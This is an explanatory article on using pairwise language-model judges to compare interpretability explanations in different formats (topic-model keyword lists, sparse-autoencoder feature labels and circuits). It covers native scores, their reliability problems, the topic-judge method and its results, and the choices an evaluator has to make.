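# Comparing explanations written in different formats with pairwise model judges

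## Why keyword lists, feature labels and circuits have no common score

An explanation system is any method that explains a text, a component inside a model, or a model's answer. Some systems output lists of words, some output short phrases, and some output diagrams. Each format has its own scores, and these have no common unit, so some evaluators use a language model as a judge. The judge compares two explanations on a stated criterion and either picks the better one or calls a tie. Many such verdicts are combined to give each system a rating.

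### Three formats

Keyword lists come from topic models, statistical programs used to find themes in a collection of documents. The best-known topic model, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a probability distribution over words. It uses word counts and ignores word order. A topic's keyword list is its highest-weighted words. For a topic learned from sports news, the list might be "game, team, season, player, coach", and the reader has to infer the theme from those words.

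A feature label describes something inside a language model. As the model reads, it represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector of numbers, its activations. The single entries of that vector, the neurons, are hard to interpret, because most of them respond in several unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that splits the vector into more readable parts, the features. Its encoder turns the activation vector a into a much longer list of feature strengths α, almost all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a sum:

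a ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₙwₙ

Each w is a fixed direction in the model's activation space, and b is a constant. Training lowers the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active features small. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which about 160 (0.24%) are active on an average token.

The directions have no names, so a second language model writes a label for each. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) give the model 40 short passages in which a feature is active, with the active tokens emphasised, and ask what the passages share. One feature is active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The model's label for it describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often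 indicating a return or a reversal.

*Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) compares keyword lists with feature labels. It runs topic models over autoencoder features instead of words, so each topic is a set of feature labels. For Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America", ordinary LDA and the feature-based version both found a religious topic. LDA's other keyword lists suggested broad poetic themes, while the other feature labels suggested historical and civic concepts, as well as race and cultural identity. This is a single poem, chosen to illustrate the method, but it gives an idea of the differences an evaluator has to weigh.

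A circuit explains how a model reached an output. It is a graph whose nodes are model components, often autoencoder-like features, and whose edges show how strongly one component influenced another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the paper's graph, "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote the word "Austin". There is also a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

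Such a graph is too large to read directly. Even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Researchers therefore group components that play a similar role into a supernode with one label, such as "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand because none of the clustering methods they tried covered every grouping they needed. Language models can now do some of this work. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* recovered a supernode for the middle step in 97 of 100 two-step prompts about capitals.

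Keyword lists, feature labels and circuits explain different things. A keyword list describes a theme in a set of documents, a feature label describes one direction in a model across all the texts the model might process, and the Dallas circuit explains one answer to one prompt. The formats do overlap a little. Supernodes carry short labels, and in *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) write feature labels from a feature's connections as well as its activations, because activations alone often miss how features interact.

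### What each native score needs

A native score is a measure that works for one explanation format only. For keyword lists the usual one is coherence, which rests on the assumption that words belonging to one theme often appear together. The standard version is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words x and y,

NPMI(x, y) = log[ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] / −log P(x, y)

where P is the share of text windows in some reference corpus that contain the word, or both words. The value is 0 when the two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts and 1 when neither ever appears without the other. Suppose that "game" appears in 2% of windows, "team" in 3%, and both in 0.6%. Chance predicts 0.06%, so the ratio is 10, and NPMI is 2.30 / 5.12 = 0.45. The score of a list is the average over all its word pairs, as *Lessons from the Bible on Modern Topics* (2018) sets out; a list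 of ten words has 45 pairs.

NPMI coherence is computed by counting words in a corpus, so it applies only to explanations that are lists of words. An evaluator can't look up how often a feature label such as "references to government policies and legal regulations" occurs in Wikipedia. They could instead count how often two features are active together, but the probabilities would then describe features rather than words, and the result would not be comparable to the original score even if it were also called NPMI. Zheng and colleagues state that NPMI coherence cannot compare models with different vocabularies, which is partly why they built their pairwise topic judge.

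Feature labels have several native scores, all based on the idea that a good label lets a reader predict where the feature is active. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts the feature's strength on every token of some test passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true strengths. For example, if the true strengths on a five-token passage are 0, 0, 6, 2, 0 and the predictions are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, the predictions peak at the right token but miss the weaker one beside it, and the correlation is 0.94.

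In detection, the model receives a whole passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it, without having to identify the exact tokens. In fuzzing, the model receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the label describes the marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so they recommend reading the two scores together. Researchers often report either score as balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate on active passages and the rejection rate on inactive ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Simulation, detection and fuzzing all require a record of where a particular feature was active, which LDA lacks because it has no features.

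Circuit faithfulness requires more than a record. The researcher has to intervene on the model. The general term faithfulness means how far an explanation matches what the model actually computes, as opposed to how convincing it reads, and the native score for circuits puts a number on it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the procedure. The researcher leaves the circuit running, sets every component outside it to that component's average activation over a dataset (mean ablation), and measures how much of the behaviour survives:

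faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, averaged over prompts, such as the margin by which the model favours the right capital over a wrong one. m(nothing) is its value when every component is set to its average. If the margin is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for nothing and 3.3 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80, where a perfect circuit would score 1. A related measure, completeness, sets the circuit's components to their averages and leaves the rest running, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

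Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas circuit with a different kind of intervention. When they suppressed the "Dallas" supernode, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features in its place, it answered "Sacramento". They needed these tests because their graph describes a more readable stand-in for the original model, and they treat the graph as a source of hypotheses about the original.

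| Format | Native score | What the score needs | Baseline value | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | NPMI coherence | Words and a reference corpus | 0 (words meet by chance) | 1 |
| Feature label | Simulation | One feature's strength on every token | 0 (no correlation) | 1 |
| Feature label | Detection, fuzzing | Passages with the feature active and inactive | 0.5 (guessing) | 1 |
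| Circuit | Faithfulness | Interventions on model components | 0 (no better than averaging out everything) | 1 |

The worked examples gave 0.45 for a word pair, 0.94 for a label and 0.80 for a circuit. All three scores lie between 0 and 1, but they measure different things. The first describes how often two words appear together in a corpus, the second how well a reader of the label guessed some activations, and the third how much of a behaviour survived an intervention. The scores can't be ranked together because there is no set rate for converting, for example, coherence into faithfulness.

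Rescaling the scores does not seem to help, because it sets the end points by convention and leaves open how the scores between them compare across formats. Ranking each system within its own format requires an assumption about how good the formats are. A keyword system in the top tenth of its format can be judged better than a mid-ranked circuit method only if keyword systems and circuit methods are about equally good overall, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out.

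### Score levels move even within one format

Native scores also appear unreliable within their own formats, which makes them harder to convert to a common scale. For example, the earlier pair "game" and "team" has an NPMI of 0.45 when the words share 0.6% of windows. In a corpus where each word has the same frequency as before but they share only 0.12% of windows, NPMI falls to 0.10, though the list has not changed. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) recommends a large external corpus such as Wikipedia, which makes scores easier to compare across datasets.

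Scoring topic models on a common corpus does not show whether the score tracks what people find coherent. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), by Hoyle and colleagues, noted that the evidence linking NPMI to human ratings came from older topic models, and that no one had checked whether it held for neural ones. Researchers still use such scores. *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026) cites the 2021 paper, calls automated coherence measures imperfect proxies for human judgment, and responds by running the same comparison with a second coherence measure.

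A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate, or switch off, parts of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the same circuit's score changed when the experimenters ablated the connections outside it instead of the components. The score was also lower when they replaced activations with ones from other prompts instead of with averages, though this difference was statistically clear only when they ablated components. The paper argues that a different ablation method might have led the original researchers to a different circuit.

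In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in feature-label scores comes from the autoencoder under test and how much from the scoring pipeline. They tested three autoencoder architectures on each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. They scored the labels on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only on the target concept. In their full breakdown, architecture accounts for between 0% and 15% of the variance. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounts for 50%, the corpus for 38% and architecture for 2%.

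The draw is the most troubling of these because it is pure chance. Across five draws from the same corpus, the mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.124 to 0.522, while mean detection stayed between 0.611 and 0.629. One feature, number 2208, received nearly identical labels on all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, which is most of the useful range. Its detection score was 0.650 every time.

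Some of the corpus effect may be genuine, since a feature that responds to programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but they find that scores agree poorly even between two collections of general web text. Their study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and they call the variance shares approximate. It also tests only whether scores are reliable, not whether they measure the right thing.

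The design of van der Ben and colleagues cannot detect a cue that is present in every setting, because such a cue adds no variance. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (December 2026), Chen examined the possibility of such a cue by asking how well a rule could score if it never saw the label or the text and knew only how the test items had been produced.

The main test used fuzzing runs for 500 features of the small language model GPT-2, stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. In each run, a scoring model had judged passages with marked tokens. The software that built the items marked the strongly active tokens in active passages. In inactive passages it placed a fixed number of marks, computed from a looser count of active tokens, so inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. Answering "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the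 fixed number gives a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

Chen gives the rule some help by supplying the fixed number. A version that uses only the marks from a run reached 0.905. In a preregistered test on 500 further features, it reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on 27 runs from a larger model, Gemma. Chen also had to reconstruct the marks, because the site stores verdicts but not marked passages.

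These results don't show that the scoring models exploited the marks. When Chen rebuilt the items so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule fell to 0.499, which is chance, while the score of the one stored scorer available for retesting changed by only 0.001. The one published gap between two autoencoders that Chen could rescore also barely changed, so Chen does not conclude that published rankings are wrong. But absolute scores are less informative than they look. A fuzzing score of 0.84 does not prove that a label is good, because counting marks alone scores 0.97.

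Simulation has a similar weakness. Most stored passages place the feature's peak on the middle token, so a rule that ignores the label and always predicts a peak there gets an average correlation of 0.732. On passages cut at random positions, the same rule gets 0.003. On these passages, Jev, a commercial model that picks among fixed answer options, scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The 0.331 is far better evidence about labels than the 0.732, but it would rank lower in a table that listed only scores.

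### Comparable without a common unit

Philosophers call things that lack a common measure incommensurable, but they have used the word in several senses. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping it for one of them. In that sense, two values are incommensurable when no cardinal scale (one with a unit, like a yardstick or a thermometer) measures both. Two items are incomparable when no ranking relation holds between them at all, so neither is better and they are not equally good.

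Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but the reverse does not follow. The ancient Greeks found that no common unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square in whole numbers, yet they knew the diagonal was longer. (Real numbers now measure both.) This section uses "incommensurable" in Chang's sense, although a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to things that cannot even be ranked. Coherence, predictive accuracy and faithfulness are incommensurable in practice because no one has a scale that measures all three, but a particular keyword list may still be better or worse than a particular set of labels.

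Calling one explanation better than another requires saying in what respect it is better. The 2007 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* describes comparison as a relation with three places: A compares with B with respect to V. Philosophers call V the covering consideration. If V does not apply to both items, they are noncomparable, so the question of whether the number four is tastier than the color blue has no answer. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post that applies the distinction to the preference data used in training language models, quotes an example from Chang in which comparison is possible. Justice and mercy may share no unit, but a state policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's political legitimacy than one parking officer's decision to let a driver off.

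A pairwise judge ranks two explanations under a stated criterion without measuring them in a common unit. This works only if the criterion applies to both explanations. "Which better captures what this poem is about?" applies to a keyword list and a set of feature labels, but not to the Dallas circuit, which doesn't involve a poem. A criterion broad enough for all three formats, such as usefulness to a reader, doesn't specify what the reader wants to do, so two judges may assume different purposes.

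The judge must also be able to apply the criterion to what it is given. This is usually only a rendering, the text or image in which an explanation appears, without activations or interventions. A rendering can show the judge whether a circuit diagram is clear, but not whether the circuit is faithful, however the question is worded.

Limiting a judge to "first", "second" or "tie" assumes that either one explanation is better or the two are equally good. Chang has argued for a fourth relation, being on a par, using Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. Neither is more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, yet they are still comparable. Other philosophers attribute such cases to vagueness. If two explanations are equally good, a small improvement to one should make it win, but if they are on a par, it may not. A keyword list and a circuit that tie could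 easily be on a par rather than equal, and the verdict alone does not show which.

Bradley-Terry ratings turn verdicts into one number per system, which places all systems on a single line and leaves no way to represent parity. Their unit measures the odds of winning with a particular judge under a particular criterion. A rating can therefore order a keyword system and a circuit method, but it doesn't provide the common unit of explanatory quality that their native scores lack.

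## Topic judge: comparing word lists with feature descriptions

Topic judge is a procedure for rating topic models that describe documents in different formats. Zheng and colleagues introduced it in July 2025, in the paper that compared topics for the Wheatley poem, and later revised it. Their models produce sets of feature labels, while the older models they wanted to beat produce keyword lists. Both kinds assign topics to documents, so a judge can read a document and decide which model's topics describe it better.

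Other papers work around the missing common score in different ways. *Beyond Top Words* (Joh and Yu, 2026) checks how well a model's topics match categories that people have already assigned to the documents. This requires a labelled collection and doesn't test the wording of the topics. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) converts features into distributions over words so that word-based tests apply to them. Topic judge needs neither human categories nor a shared vocabulary, but it depends on the judge's verdicts being reliable.

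### The systems and the documents

Zheng and colleagues rate eight systems, five of them word-based. LDA is the oldest of these. The embedded topic model (ETM) places words and topics in one vector space, so words with similar meanings can support the same topic. BERTopic clusters vector representations of the documents and then picks each cluster's typical words. The other two, D-VAE and FASTopic, are also neural models.

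The other three systems are feature-based versions of LDA, ETM and BERTopic, which the paper calls mechanistic topic models. The researchers found the features with an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma 2-9B and took the labels from Neuronpedia. This gives three matched pairs, such as LDA and feature-based LDA, that use largely the same topic-finding method but different vocabularies.

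The revised paper covers eight collections: newsgroup posts, summaries of bills from the US Congress, Wikipedia articles, Yelp reviews, news stories, Reddit comments that express emotions (GoEmotions), poems (PoemSum) and stories written from prompts. The first version covered five of these, all but the Yelp reviews, the news stories and the stories written from prompts.

### One comparison, step by step

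A comparison starts with two models and a randomly drawn document. For each model, the procedure takes up to two topics with the most weight in that document. A second limit, at 75% of the document's total weight, can reduce this to one. For example, a document with 80% of its weight on one topic appears with only that topic, while a document with 45% and 25% on its top two topics appears with both. Each model has its own weights, so one side may show one topic and the other two.

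The paper then tries two ways of rendering the topics. The "top features" rendering shows a word-based topic as its ten highest-weighted words. It shows a feature-based topic as its ten highest-weighted labels, or its top five if the document has two topics.

In the "summary" rendering, the language model GPT-4.1 first condenses each topic into a phrase of at most one sentence. Its instructions are to name the theme the items share, leave out details that belong to only a few items, and choose the more general wording when unsure. The same instructions apply to keyword lists and feature labels, so the judge receives two short phrases of the same kind.

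GPT-4.1 is also the judge. It receives the document, the criterion and the two sets of topics, marked A and B. The criterion is how well each set captures the document's general meaning, including emotional content and style as well as subject matter. The judge should briefly explain its reasons, then pick the set that gives the better overall summary. It may call a tie only if the sets are very similar and it can't choose between them.

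Including emotion and style in the criterion affects the result. A label such as "expressions of disbelief or surprise" describes tone directly, while a keyword list can usually only hint at it. This criterion is reasonable for studying tone, but someone sorting documents by subject would want a narrower one, which might well produce different ratings.

Eight models make 28 pairs, and each pair gets 100 comparisons, for a total of 2,800 verdicts per collection. A Bradley-Terry model converts these verdicts into Elo ratings with an average of 1500, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

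### What a win combines

A model can lose a comparison either because it assigned the wrong topics to the document or because it assigned good topics that the rendering expresses badly.

Older tests of topic quality don't include the document. In the intrusion test, for example, an evaluator sees five items from one topic and one from another, and must find the odd one out. In the first version of the paper, D-VAE had the highest intrusion accuracy of all eight models on Wikipedia articles (0.91) but the lowest topic judge rating (1305 with top features). The words in its topics clearly belong together, but the judge rarely chose those topics over a rival's as the better description of the article. This is the main argument for topic judge, since a person who uses a topic model to explore a collection needs topics that fit the documents.

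The drawback is that a rating can't show which of the two reasons applies. Joh and Yu provide an example in which the two diverge. They trained autoencoders on representations of whole documents, had a language model label the features, and gave each label a detection test. On newsgroup posts, they raised the number of features that a document may activate from 8 to 32. The match between the model's topics and the actual newsgroups improved from 0.56 to 0.66 (micro-F1, maximum 1), but the share of features whose labels passed the test fell from 35.2% to 13.8%. Topic judge would give the second version a single rating, which wouldn't separate its better sorting of documents from its worse explanations.

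### The results

The revised paper has 16 sets of ratings, one for each combination of eight collections and two renderings. A feature-based model has the highest rating in 14 of them. Each set also includes three matched pairs of a feature-based model and its word-based counterpart, and the feature-based model has the higher rating in 42 of the 48 pairs.

The lead is largest on short or abstract texts. This was already visible in the first version, where the feature-based models led in 24 of 30 contests. The table gives their average Elo lead over their counterparts in that version.

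| Collection | Top features | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | +3 | +50 |
| Congressional bills | −121 | +4 |
| Wikipedia articles | +63 | +80 |
| Emotional Reddit comments | +225 | +178 |
| Poems | +136 | +78 |

The biggest lead in that version is on the Reddit comments, where feature-based LDA with top features has 1740 points and LDA has 1453. This 287-point gap means the judge should prefer the feature-based model in about 84% of comparisons.

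Part of the explanation is probably that a word-based model has little data per document. After preprocessing, a Reddit comment contains about seven words that LDA can count. The feature-based version gets 24 feature counts from the same comment, and these reflect how a large language model processed the words in context. A poem provides 77 words or 295 feature counts.

Feature-based LDA's lead over LDA can reflect differences in the topics they find as well as in format. Zheng and colleagues checked whether the two versions find the same topics by correlating how strongly each topic is present across the documents. On bills and Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the feature-based topics have a correlation of at least 0.5 with some LDA topic, but almost none do on the Reddit comments and poems. The rating difference on bills is therefore close to a format gap, which is the difference between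 two systems that differ mainly in the format of their explanations. On poems, feature-based LDA with top features leads LDA by 89 points, but that lead reflects differences in both format and the topics found.

### How the bills ranking reversed

The congressional bills are the clearest exception to the general result. In the revised paper, feature-based LDA trails LDA by 192 rating points with top features (1571 to 1763) but leads by 60 with summaries (1638 to 1578).

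| Rendering | LDA | Feature-based LDA | Gap | Expected share of wins for feature-based LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top features | 1763 | 1571 | −192 | 25% |
| Summaries | 1578 | 1638 | +60 | 59% |

The result shifts by 252 points between the two rows, which use the same judge, criterion and collection and differ only in rendering. An evaluator who had run only one of them would have reported a clear winner. That winner would have depended on the rendering, which many readers would consider a matter of presentation.

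Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to the model having judged the raw feature labels less specifically relevant to the bills than LDA's precise keywords. Legislation contains many distinctive terms, and a list of them quickly identifies a bill's subject. A typical label from a feature-based topic on the bills, "references to labor conditions and economic structures", would fit many bills.

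The paper also reports spurious labels in both the bills and the newsgroup posts, meaning labels that don't belong in their topic. One topic, whose documents discuss the Armenian genocide, included a label about Azerbaijani music and instruments. The researchers use a language model to filter out such labels, but some remain.

Other results in the paper support the view that the wording, not the topics themselves, caused the 192-point deficit. The correlations show that the two models find mostly similar themes in the bills. Their topics also match human-assigned categories about equally well. On purity, which measures how far each topic stays within one category, feature-based LDA scores 0.52 and LDA scores 0.50. On normalized mutual information, another measure of the match, they score 0.53 and 0.51.

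Summarizing could close such a gap in two ways. The instruction to keep only what the items share removes stray labels, which helps the feature-based model, and the instruction to prefer general wording removes the precise terms that were LDA's advantage. The ratings can't be used to measure these two effects. LDA drops by 185 points between the renderings and feature-based LDA gains 67, but the average is fixed at 1500 within each rendering, and the judge never compared a keyword list with its own summary. LDA's drop therefore shows only that it did less well against models whose topics had also been summarized, not that its summaries describe bills worse than its keywords do. Putting LDA's keywords and summaries into the same contest would settle that question with little extra work.

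The size of the swing is also less certain than its direction. In the first version of the paper, feature-based LDA trailed by 153 points with top features and led by one point with summaries, a swing of 154 points.

Summaries also don't always favour the feature-based models. In the first version, summaries helped these models on newsgroup posts, bills and Wikipedia articles, but the models' lead shrank on Reddit comments and poems. This may be because a general phrase loses the emotional detail in the raw labels, though the paper doesn't test this.

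Which rating to use depends on what people will read. If they will see raw keywords and labels, the top-features rating is relevant. If a language model will summarize the topics first, the summary rating is relevant, but it measures the topic model and the summarizer together.

### Unequal amounts of text

With top features, the judge sees about 2.5 to 15 times as much text on the feature-based side as on the word-based side. The prompt describes feature labels as about 5 to 15 words long, and the feature-based side has ten labels, or about 50 to 150 words, whether the document has one topic or two. The word-based side has 10 words for a document with one topic and 20 words for a document with two.

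A longer explanation has more chances to include both details that fit and details that don't, so the effect of length on the ratings depends on how the judge treats the ones that don't.

Length can't fully explain the results, because the longer side lost on the bills. In the first version, the feature-based models also won 14 of 15 contests with summaries, which put both sides in the same short form, and only 10 of 15 with top features. If extra text were the main source of their lead, the lead should have been smaller with summaries.

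### The Whitman example

One of the few verdicts that the appendix prints in full shows how the judge handles misses. The document is Walt Whitman's poem about a live-oak in Louisiana. The speaker sees the tree growing alone and wonders how it can put out "joyous leaves" without a companion, which the speaker could not do. The speaker takes a twig home, where it is a reminder of "manly love".

Set A comes from a word-based model. Its first topic begins "tree, plants, leaves, trees, green", and its second is mostly about the seasons, with words like "spring", "winter" and "snow". Set B comes from a feature-based model and has two topics of five labels each. The first topic has a label about poetry in general, followed by one each about flowering plants, autumn foliage, agricultural practices and the biochemical properties of plants. The second has labels for companionship, longing, humor,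 doubt and existential questions about trust. Set A has 20 words and Set B has 74.

The judge chose B. It wrote that A covered nature and the seasons but missed the themes of solitude, companionship and longing. It flagged irrelevant material in B, such as humor and agricultural practices, but still rated B better at capturing the poem's emotional depth.

Choosing Set B is defensible, because the poem uses a tree to talk about loneliness and a description that mentions only the tree misses the point. By a rough count, though, only four or five of Set B's ten labels fit the poem, and one of those, "literary elements and themes related to poetry", would fit every poem in the collection. About half of Set A's keywords also fit. The two sets are therefore nearly level in accuracy, but B is better if what matters is whether the poem's main idea appears anywhere. The criterion, which is the better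 overall summary, allows either standard, and the judge seems to have used the second.

In another published verdict, on summaries of a bill, the judge gave more weight to precision. The bill changes how much school improvement money the government reserves for outlying areas and for Indian education. One set had broad phrases about educational policies and financial management. The judge preferred the other, which named primary and secondary education funding and US regions and territories, because it was more specific. This verdict is sensible, as is the one on the poem, where the judge tolerated loose labels. But together they suggest that the judge penalises stray or vague material more in some documents than in others, which may be part of why the feature-based models do so well on poems.

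### The order of A and B

Language models that compare two texts can favour one because of its position, so evaluators usually randomize the order or run each comparison both ways. Zheng and colleagues say they draw the document at random, but they do not state how they decide which model becomes Set A. Their appendix gives the prompt and settings but no rule for the order. The total of 2,800 verdicts doesn't show whether they swapped the order, because it is exactly 100 per pair and any swaps would fall within each hundred.

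The judge chose B in all three verdicts printed in the first version. In the two that use top features, the keyword list is A and the feature labels are B. Three examples picked as illustrations are far too few to show a bias, but they are consistent with the word-based models always coming first.

Suppose the judge picked the feature descriptions 55% of the time when they and the word lists were equally good. This bias would give every feature-based model about 35 extra points over its word-based counterpart. Correcting for it would leave most of a 287-point lead, but would cut the 60-point lead on summarized bills to 25 and erase smaller leads, such as the 20 points that separate the two versions of LDA on Wikipedia articles in the first version. The 252-point swing on the bills would not change, because a constant bias would raise the feature-based model equally in both renderings.

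## Setting one question and showing each format to the judge

Topic judge can use the same question for keyword lists and feature labels because a topic model attaches both to a document that the judge can read. A comparison that includes circuits has no shared object like this, so a judge asked to pick "the better explanation" must first guess what the explanation is for, and its guess may change from one pair to the next.

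### Four things to fix before the first comparison

An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the thing explained, the intended reader, the criterion and the evidence that the judge may consult.

The evaluator should choose something to explain that every system in the comparison addresses. If the choice is the model's answer "Austin" to the Dallas prompt, a circuit addresses it directly, and feature labels address it in part if they describe features that were active on that prompt. A topic model has no access to the computation, so its keyword list can only describe the prompt's subject. Choosing the prompt's subject instead would favor the topic model. No choice is neutral between the three formats, so the evaluator should report the choice along with the ratings.

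What counts as clear depends on the intended reader. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* includes the feature label "say capital city". Interpretability researchers use "say" for features that make the model more likely to produce a word, but other readers could easily mistake the label for an instruction.

The criterion matters even when all the explanations have the same format. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains the moves of agents in simple grid games. In one game, an engineer clears rubble so a medic can reach the victims. The researchers wrote the rules the agents follow, so a program can look up an agent's actual intention and generate a true explanation of each move.

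The study compares three ways of getting a language model to explain an agent's move. The model receives a path through a decision tree that imitates the agent, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or no record of the agent's behaviour. GPT-4o then ranks the three explanations on five criteria, including correctness and informativeness (whether the explanation contains enough information for a reader to understand the move).

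Explanations based on the decision tree ranked first most often in almost every setting. The exception was GPT-4's explanations of moves in Pacman, where those based on the decision tree were the most informative in 49% of cases, against 22% for those written without any record, but the most correct in 32%, against 40%. Zhang and colleagues observe elsewhere that a model without a record tends to be cautious in its assumptions, and a cautious explanation contains less that can be wrong. If an evaluator had asked GPT-4o only for the best explanation, the result would have mixed the two rankings in unknown proportions.

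The evidence is whatever the judge may consult besides the two explanations, such as the text, the model's answer, activation records or the results of interventions. This evidence limits which criteria the judge can apply.

### Why a judge can rate fit but not faithfulness

Suppose a judge sees the Dallas prompt, the answer "Austin" and two explanations. According to one, the model worked out the state and then its capital, and according to the other, it had memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. Two models could both answer "Austin", one by each route. The judge's input would be the same for both, so its verdict can't depend on which route the model took. If the judge prefers the two-step explanation, it is right about one model and wrong about the other. The judge can still rate fit, meaning how well an explanation agrees with the text and answer, but here both explanations fit.

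In the rescue game, the researchers picked out moves that two strategies would both produce. For example, an engineer might go east whether it clears rubble as soon as possible or explores every room first. GPT-4 tended to assume that agents prioritized clearing rubble or rescuing victims. An expert checked 20 such moves by agents that were in fact exploring, ten by the engineer and ten by the medic. The decision-tree explanations named the right strategy for 90% of these moves, and the other two methods never did. The explanations from those two methods still fitted the visible move, so only someone who knew the agents' rules could tell that they were false.

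A plausible explanation can sway a judge even when the judge has the decisive evidence, so giving it more evidence won't always help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer. Their main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, about medical images, charts and pictures that often cause models to report things that aren't there.

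Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification, they rejected 29.7%. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To find out whether the judges had become better informed or merely more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)  c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, R is the share of right answers that it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. The average rates give d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46 without an explanation, and d′ = 0.61 and c = −0.84 with plain justifications. The explanations mostly made the judges more lenient, since the change in c is large while the paper's confidence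 intervals for the average change in d′ include zero.

Persuasive arguments written with 41 techniques had no more effect than plain justifications. Generic text that didn't specifically support the answer made the judges slightly stricter. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not reject fewer wrong answers in the main test, so not every judge has this weakness. Warning the judge to be careful, or having it solve the problem before judging, gave limited protection that varied between models.

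The main experiments rate single answers, so they don't show how much pairwise verdicts would change. If both explanations in a pair made the judge equally lenient, the effect might cancel out. Canceling is less likely when one explanation is a keyword list, which contains no argument, and the other is a sentence about how the model reached its answer. It is probably safest to ask the judge only about fit and clarity and to measure faithfulness separately, with interventions.

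### Raw output, summaries, length limits and images

After settling the question, the evaluator has to choose how to show each format to the judge. Every choice loses some information and credits the explanation system with another party's skill.

Raw output is closest to what the system produced, including its mistakes. It works for keyword lists and feature labels, but a judge that can't find the main path through a raw circuit may choose the other explanation for that reason alone. The rating then partly measures how easily that judge reads each format.

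A second model can summarize every explanation in the same style. Summaries lose exact terms as well as errors, and the choice to summarize can decide the result, as it did when the ranking on congressional bills reversed. The quality of a summary also depends partly on the summarizer. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated pipeline to describe groups of neurons in circuits, and one group's final label is more precise than the description it summarizes. The description of what activates the group mentions Dallas, but also "hard drinks" and Virginia Beach, while the label is "Texas Dallas". The summarizer, Claude Opus 4.6, normally receives the strongest example texts along with the descriptions, so it may have taken the more precise wording from those texts. A judge that reads only the label would overrate the description's precision.

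To test whether the summarizer is supplying the content itself, an evaluator can give it the wrong explanation, such as one written for another prompt, and see whether the resulting summary still wins comparisons.

An equal length limit prevents a system from winning just by writing more, but it affects the formats differently. Ten words are enough for a complete keyword list, one or two feature labels, or only a fragment of a circuit. Cutting every explanation off at the limit favors systems that put their most important content first. If a model instead rewrites every explanation to fit the limit, the rating also reflects that model's choices about what to keep.

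The last choice is whether to show the judge text or images. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to compare pairs of agent outputs, which are documents, web pages and videos rather than explanations. The researchers turn documents into page images, web pages into screenshots and videos into evenly spaced frames, and they include text files up to a length limit. This lets one judge compare all the formats, but the judge cannot try the buttons on a web page or see whether an animation moves smoothly.

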